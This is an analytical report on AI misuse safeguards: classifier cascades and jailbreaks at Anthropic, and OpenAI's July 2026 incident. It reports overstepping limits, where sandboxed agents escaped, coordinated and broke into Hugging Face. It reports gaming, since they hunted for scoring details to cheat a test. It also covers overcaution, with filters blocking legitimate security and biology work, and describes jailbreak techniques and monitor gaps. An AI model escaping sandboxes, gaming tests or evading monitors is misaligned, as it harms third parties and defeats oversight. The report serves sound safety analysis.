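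Anthropic first released models with this sort of protection in May 2025. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards met the deployment standard in the company's scaling policy, which sets out the protections it requires as its models become more capable. Anthropic both wrote that standard and judged whether the safeguards met it.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

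Further testing exposed a weakness in splitting the work between two classifiers. Attackers could get past the input classifier by breaking a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. They could also have the model answer in coded language, which looked innocent to the output classifier because it couldn't read the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such tricks often make the model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. This drop offers some protection, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that harms the answers less.

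Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier because another input or output filter would have had the same blind spot. It checks the request first, then checks the answer together with the request, in batches, as the model writes. Red-teamers then found serious flaws less than half as often, but compute use rose by 50% because a larger classifier had to read the answers.

Screening exchanges with a smaller classifier first reduced the compute needed. This classifier, about a third the size of the main one, read every exchange and passed on the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, the pair uses about 0.43 units on average, because every exchange takes a third of a unit and a tenth of them take a full unit more. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a factor of three came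 from a more efficient main classifier.

In this arrangement, called a cascade, the second classifier checks only the exchanges that the first one flags, as in the earlier example. Because both classifiers have to flag an exchange before the system blocks it, the second stage saves money and reduces false blocks but can't reduce misses. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted many false alarms, since these lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

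The production version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it reuses the protected model's calculations. The probe scored every exchange and sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores in nearly equal parts to decide whether to block. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also uses cascades that begin with a probe.

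The probe also provides some of the best evidence so far that adding a different kind of safeguard helps more than adding another of the same kind. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, its scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and used less compute. Littlewood and Miller's formula predicts this for layers that tend to fail on different inputs. These results don't measure *β*, however, because the attackers in that sample had not been trying to beat both layers at once.

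| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

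A serious flaw here means an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. The computing overhead has clearly fallen, with the production version adding only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the flaw counts are so small. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break and each flaw was independent, the last would still have had at most one of their 14 combined flaws about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty. By the time Anthropic tested the last two systems, it had also raised the top reward to $35,000 and given participants more help, which probably made those tests harder to pass.

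The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with its rebuilt version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of production queries, the fall is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals when it moved from the cascade to the probe, which cut compute eightfold.

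### Claude Fable 5: fewer false blocks, no published miss rate

A refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, including the many who never ask about biology. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. With Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model released in 2026, the burden on people with biology questions became severe.

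Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that was unavailable elsewhere, and the company estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. With the broad filter, people could use the model for other subjects in the meantime, and blocked biology queries fell back to Claude Opus 5.

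The people affected included patients asking about symptoms or lab results, students, and doctors with clinical questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with detailed exemptions for these uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Legitimate work in these fields can look exactly like preparation for an attack. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

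Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for the old classifier or the new one, but said it had verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use work can serve good or bad ends). Without miss rates, the 85% figure covers only half of the trade-off. Fallbacks can fall because the classifier is better at telling the cases apart, or because a looser threshold lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says that its classifier has become better at this and that it now blocks less of the safety margin, but outsiders can't calculate how much of the reduction came from letting more harmful requests through.

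### Asking Claude to judge its own conversation

The classifiers described so far have to decide within seconds. In June 2026 Anthropic began using another layer, self-assessment, which can work more slowly. After Claude replies, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the request, with a one-sentence explanation.

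Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, tested the method on Fable 5. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It needs little extra computing because the model still has the conversation in its working memory. The increase is under 2%, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

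These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, not the share of real misuse caught. If both systems miss the same harmful conversation, it doesn't count as a miss. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also trained Claude for this task on examples produced by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so Claude may well have learned to miss some of what that model misses.

A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for blocking, as the earlier example of ten million conversations showed. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer each night and sends accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team. If false flags were independent, an account with 20 harmless conversations a day would collect five or more in one day about once in 730,000 days. In practice they are not independent, because a toxicologist, for example, asks similar questions every day,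 so some professionals' accounts will keep reaching the safety team. This reduces their privacy somewhat but doesn't interrupt their work.

The layer has found misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it revealed that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

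The independence of self-assessment is disputed. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) points out that the model doing the assessment is the one that has just answered. A jailbreak that gets Claude to cooperate may also get it to report that nothing was wrong, whereas a separate classifier is less capable but has not already been misled by the attacker. One result supports this concern. When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so it stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. 凤凰网 gives a different explanation, though both could be true: attackers could see which messages triggered a block and kept rewording them until one got through.

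A safeguard that shares the protected model's weights doesn't necessarily share its failures. The linear probe also depends on the protected model, yet its errors differed from those of the external classifiers. Self-assessment also judges the conversation after the answer is complete, when a request split into harmless-looking pieces may be easier to recognise. The most useful test would count only conversations in which Claude had been tricked into giving a harmful answer. The 78% can also include conversations in which Claude refused, and those should be easy for it to flag. Until results from such a test are available, it is safer to treat self-assessment as a good complement to external classifiers but a doubtful backup for Claude's own refusals.

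This kind of monitoring is difficult when business customers' contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

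### What red-teaming hours can show

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour had the same chance of success, this result would imply with 95% confidence that testers would find one no more than once every 580 hours or so, on average. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in a week and a half. Even under that generous assumption, the test doesn't rule out that a small, determined team would find one within a month.

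The hours are not equivalent either, because a bounty's result depends mostly on the skill of the people who enter it. The bounty programme for the two-stage cascade found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues estimates risk from the time that safeguards add to an attacker's project, so an estimate based on human red-teamers would be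 far too optimistic if attackers had a tool like this. Attackers would still have to run it against Anthropic's live service, where thousands of suspicious requests should get an account banned.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases of actual misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse. WDBO reports that in one of these attempts, someone asked Claude to support work on making a virus more harmful. Only one of the report's cases involved Fable or Mythos models, and in that case someone used a model's answers to train another. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic can report only what it detected, and people with bad intentions may have preferred less protected models.

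Red-teaming also tests a safeguard only where the safeguard is running. It can expose faults in the surrounding software, as it did in 2025, when an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit a programming error that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a much larger gap that red-teaming could not expose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the biology classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. This was a common-cause failure, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging needed to notice that the blocking was off.

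Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the human side of those conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but it now thinks it more likely that similar gaps remain undiscovered. It has raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can demand an outside audit of these reports, but according to The Next Web it had not asked for one.

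## Claude Fable 5: cyber safeguards, blocked users and a government order

Fable 5's cybersecurity filters frustrated programmers and security staff much as its biology filters frustrated patients and students. They also led to a dispute with the US government within three days of the launch.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to vetted organisations. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, the government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier.

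Anthropic offered the model in two forms because attackers and defenders need much the same help. Both have to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an intruder could use, whether to break in or to fix them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), Anthropic gave the first Mythos model in April to about 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could patch their systems before hackers found the flaws. In June it said it would add another 150.

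### The layers around Fable 5

Anthropic lists four layers against cyber misuse: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, the request was sent to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user was notified. To support the monitoring, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on the two new models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

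Fable 5 did well in testing before its launch. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also refused every single-message request from one testing partner for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But single messages and known techniques are easier to block than other attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes one of the testers saying that two more days of work had extended the jailbreak to "sometimes allow for multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls", meaning that the model took harmful actions with software tools instead of only answering questions.

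Anthropic had said at the launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. It used a form of marginal risk to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the layered safeguards made the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

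The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the share for cybersecurity alone was lower. As with biology, though, a few users can be affected far more often than average, and the filters could be interrupting most of a security analyst's sessions.

### Four kinds of cyber request

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to tell apart.

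| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
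| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; most blocks are mistakes |

Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software to test whether an intruder could. Anthropic still blocks them because it thinks they help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use is harder to handle because a penetration test is legitimate work if the system's owner has agreed to it and a crime otherwise, and it is seldom clear from the wording of a request whether the owner has agreed.

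Vulnerability finding can fall into either dual-use category, depending on what competing models can do. This policy makes sense because everyone benefits if defenders quickly find the flaws that any attacker could find with another model. But it is difficult to enforce, because a classifier often has to decide before anyone knows how well hidden a flaw is, and the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

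### What a wider safety margin costs

Suppose a classifier scores every cyber request from 0 to 100, with higher scores for requests that look more dangerous, and handles 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. With these invented numbers, the table shows what happens as the developer lowers the score at which the classifier blocks a request.

| Block scores of at least | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Extra false blocks for each extra harmful request caught |
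|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 300 | – |
| 60 | 150 | 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 40 | 50 | 3,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 10,000 | 175 |

Two-thirds of the requests above 80 are harmful, compared with only about a quarter of those between 60 and 80, so anything the developer blocks below 80 is part of the safety margin. Each time the developer widens the margin, it catches fewer additional harmful requests than the time before and blocks many more harmless ones.

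The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful request by 20 points, a developer who blocks only at 80 will miss nearly all of them. One who blocks at 40 will miss 150, because most of the requests originally scored far enough above 40 to stay above it. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreaks reported by then had reached only the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous requests just beyond it, and had not unlocked the dangerous abilities that the filters exist to block.

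Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 made this more tolerable. In the example, lowering the threshold from 40 to 20 is worthwhile only if missing one harmful request does at least 175 times as much damage as one unnecessary fallback. That is easy to believe if the request is for help attacking a hospital, but much harder to believe if a free scanning tool already does what the user asked for.

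### The order of 12 June

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. It barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the letter as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The department did not publish the order, explain it or say what would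 satisfy it. Because the government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that it was singling the company out.

Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from the press. According to SiliconANGLE, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could be useful in cyberattacks. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak and that Amodei refused, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a weak source. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention any such request. In it, the company said that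 the government had provided only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but for two weeks it took a defensive tool away from some of the people best placed to stop such attacks. Foreign partners lost access for longer.

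### What counted as a failure

Amazon's researchers had used the bypass to get Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. By the end of June, neither side disputed that the bypass worked, but they disagreed about whether it mattered.

Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so no developer could release a frontier model if a single one were grounds for recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people.

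The government's action still had some justification. Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers extracted, and more determined users might have extracted more with the same technique. The model behind Fable 5's filters is also far more capable than Haiku 4.5, so a flaw in those filters is potentially more serious even if the first output it lets through is harmless. Officials heard about the problem three days after the launch and could not yet know its extent. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it was judging its own product. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general but doesn't directly show how serious this jailbreak was.

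The published evidence favours Anthropic on this particular finding. It supports an 18-day ban less well than a pause of a few days for government testers to check the company's account. The two sides had no agreed test. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak added to existing tools, while the government seems to have treated the bypass itself as the failure, or at least as enough reason to pause and investigate.

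The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well it would block new techniques, or even variations on the old one. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which it lists as benign uses, and gave no figure for the increase. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's analysis of the jailbreak is right, the fix probably improved security only a little, and ordinary programmers bore much of the burden of getting the model back.

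### Blocked defenders

*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, calls the launch version's filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model". It also describes an early mistake in how Anthropic handled blocked users, when Fable 5 gave worse answers to requests about training frontier AI models without telling anyone. Researchers objected that this made the model impossible to trust, and within about a day Anthropic switched to a fallback that it disclosed to users. A fallback does less harm when users know about it, because they can then look for a better answer elsewhere.

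Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Security professionals have a more serious complaint, which is that filters meant for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. Bianco (2026) calls this friction the "safety penalty". An analyst may need a model to untangle malicious code or explain an exploit during a live attack, and each refusal means doing the work by hand while the intruder continues. Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When an OpenAI model broke into its systems in July 2026, the cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate. Its staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves. Few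 organisations have Hugging Face's expertise in running their own models, and most would have been stuck for longer. Bianco does not name the model that refused, so the episode is evidence about filters in general, not Fable 5 in particular.

Bianco also argues that attackers can download a model with few restrictions instead of jailbreaking one. The best of these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. If the same is true of hacking ability, strict filters on Fable 5 hinder defenders considerably while doing little to stop attackers.

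Later figures suggest that the remaining gap between Mythos and other models is small but important. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2, the November version, rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. So other models can find most of what Mythos finds, but an attacker may need only one bug that nobody else has noticed. Defenders who have only Fable lose the chance to find those same bugs.

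Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Fable 5.1, released in September, made roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. In early testing, Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cyber blocks than 5.1. A user who got both full reductions would see about a sixth as many blocks as before. Anthropic says 5.2's safeguards are as robust as 5.1's, but, as with the biology retuning, the drop in blocks is hard to judge without a miss rate.

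### Verified access and its costs

Checking who is asking avoids the problem that a request's wording rarely shows its purpose. A penetration-testing company can prove that it exists, has clients and has their authorisation for the work. Douglas McKee, of the security company Rapid7, expected Fable to become the everyday tool and Mythos the power tool for vetted teams. In comments collected in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026), he argued that Anthropic had to keep getting Mythos to such teams if defenders were to keep pace with attackers.

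By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic also restricted some access by task instead of by user. Enterprise customers could use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, but only inside Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed.

Verification takes time, so an organisation that first applies for access to Mythos during an attack will get it too late. At the June launch Anthropic had promised a broader access programme "soon", but attackers with unrestricted models did not have to wait for access.

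It also reduces privacy. Applicants have to identify themselves, and under the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic held records that, for a security company, could include unfixed flaws in its clients' systems. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns business customers that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now related. In September Anthropic introduced an alternative for businesses that it says protects them as well as keeping no data would, while still letting it police misuse.

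The greatest difficulty is deciding whom to leave out. Anthropic's early Mythos programme covered fewer than 200 organisations even after the June expansion, while OpenAI gave a comparable model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to hundreds and planned to add thousands. A large bank can get through vetting more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, although attackers may be just as interested in the volunteer's code. The June order applied a crude test, nationality, which is a poor indicator of whether someone is a criminal, and it shut out members of Anthropic's own staff. A wider programme would help more defenders but also create more accounts for attackers to steal.

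### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

After the export controls ended, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to rate cyber jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four separate scores determine a jailbreak's level.

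| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other tools or weaker models do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
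| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can then raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. In its example, no other tool could find Log4Shell at that time, so a jailbroken model that found it would have given attackers something valuable. The same finding today would give them nothing, because every scanner detects it.

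By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak added little or no capability, so the scale would have put the finding at or near the bottom. The draft thus builds in the test that Anthropic had defended in June. The test is sensible, but it makes the first score decisive, and a developer has an interest in that score being low. The score would be more credible if someone other than the developer assigned it, after trying to push the technique further than the original reporter did. Even if officials and companies agreed on a score, they could disagree about which level justifies taking a model away from its users.

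### The November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

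When Amodei announced this pause, he also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the initial training of Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons for the training delay as securing the company's model weights and improving alignment. The release pause has no fixed length and depends on the quality of the filters.

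Keeping Fable 5.2 on sale while holding back its successors is consistent if the required standard rises with the damage that a safeguard failure could do. Amodei (2026) announced both measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that developers can never reduce risks to zero but can make them "very small" with the right choices. For now Anthropic decides what level of risk is small enough, though Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal standards centre determine when a pause is warranted.

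## Agents with tool access: isolation, monitoring and approval prompts

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can run code, open web pages, send email or spend money without a person carrying out each step. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, somebody still has to act on it, but an agent can do the damage itself within seconds. It can also do damage that its user never intended, by using forbidden methods to complete a task or by obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Developers limit what agents can access, monitor what they do, and ask people to approve risky steps.

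### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents on its research systems in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and meant them to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face staff then had trouble finding a model that would help them investigate.

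Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimated that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

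No person had told the agents to do this. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from that group. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but inferred from a published description that the scorer would also check their methods. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check methods, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

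OpenAI had run the test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's versions of both could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

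People missed warnings too. An internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' activity was. OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and it took another day to connect it to the attack.

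### The rebuilt layers

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new security measures, wider monitoring and more alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output could compromise. Network controls separate the riskier work from the internet and other internal systems. OpenAI designed them so that even if one workload or service is compromised, an agent would still have to get past another barrier to escape. This helps only if the same flaw doesn't open both barriers. OpenAI has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and begun building automated tests in which its own models attack the boundaries.

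The monitoring is a cascade, like Anthropic's biology classifiers. Detectors that use little computing power check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These investigators use more computing power at each stage and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The sequence matters because many steps in a break-in, such as reading a file or checking a network setting, are also part of ordinary programming.

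OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

An agent could still keep working for up to an hour between detection and the pause. In July the agents exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so they could do a lot in that time. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems. That would remove most of the delay, but also the people who might recognise a false alarm before it interrupts weeks of work.

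OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The requirement covers every use of tools by Astra, a newer model, because OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. This closes the gap in coverage that mattered most in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so that result is weak evidence about how well they would detect a different kind of attack.

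The alignment work is meant to make such behaviour less likely. OpenAI is training models to recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. Judging by the July records, both could help. Some agents declined to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". Another hesitated over running unauthorised code, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO".

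### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run a model rather than train it) of the work it monitors. If monitored agents use 100 units, monitoring uses roughly 20 more, or a sixth of the combined total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as giving up a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the share, since unmonitored work carries no such overhead. The 20% is still far more than the 1% or so that Anthropic's probe-based classifier added, probably in part because monitoring an agent requires following a long series of actions instead of judging one exchange.

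The delays may have been a greater burden. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new systems, with safety research given priority. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs on hold after that.

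Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct response to Hugging Face specifically, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole cost to one incident.

According to eWeek, a spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers. If so, the company that created the risk is paying for most of the protection against it. By contrast, ordinary programmers and security staff bore much of the burden of Fable 5's cyber filters. OpenAI's monitoring may still affect customers indirectly by delaying new models.

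OpenAI itself decided when the work was safe enough to resume. It wanted evidence from smaller training runs, tests of the models' behaviour and checks on the safeguards before restarting the largest run. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI did not specify in either of its August posts how much remaining risk would be acceptable. Hugging Face, which had suffered from the previous arrangement, had no formal part in the decision as OpenAI describes it.

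### Where the layers could still fail together

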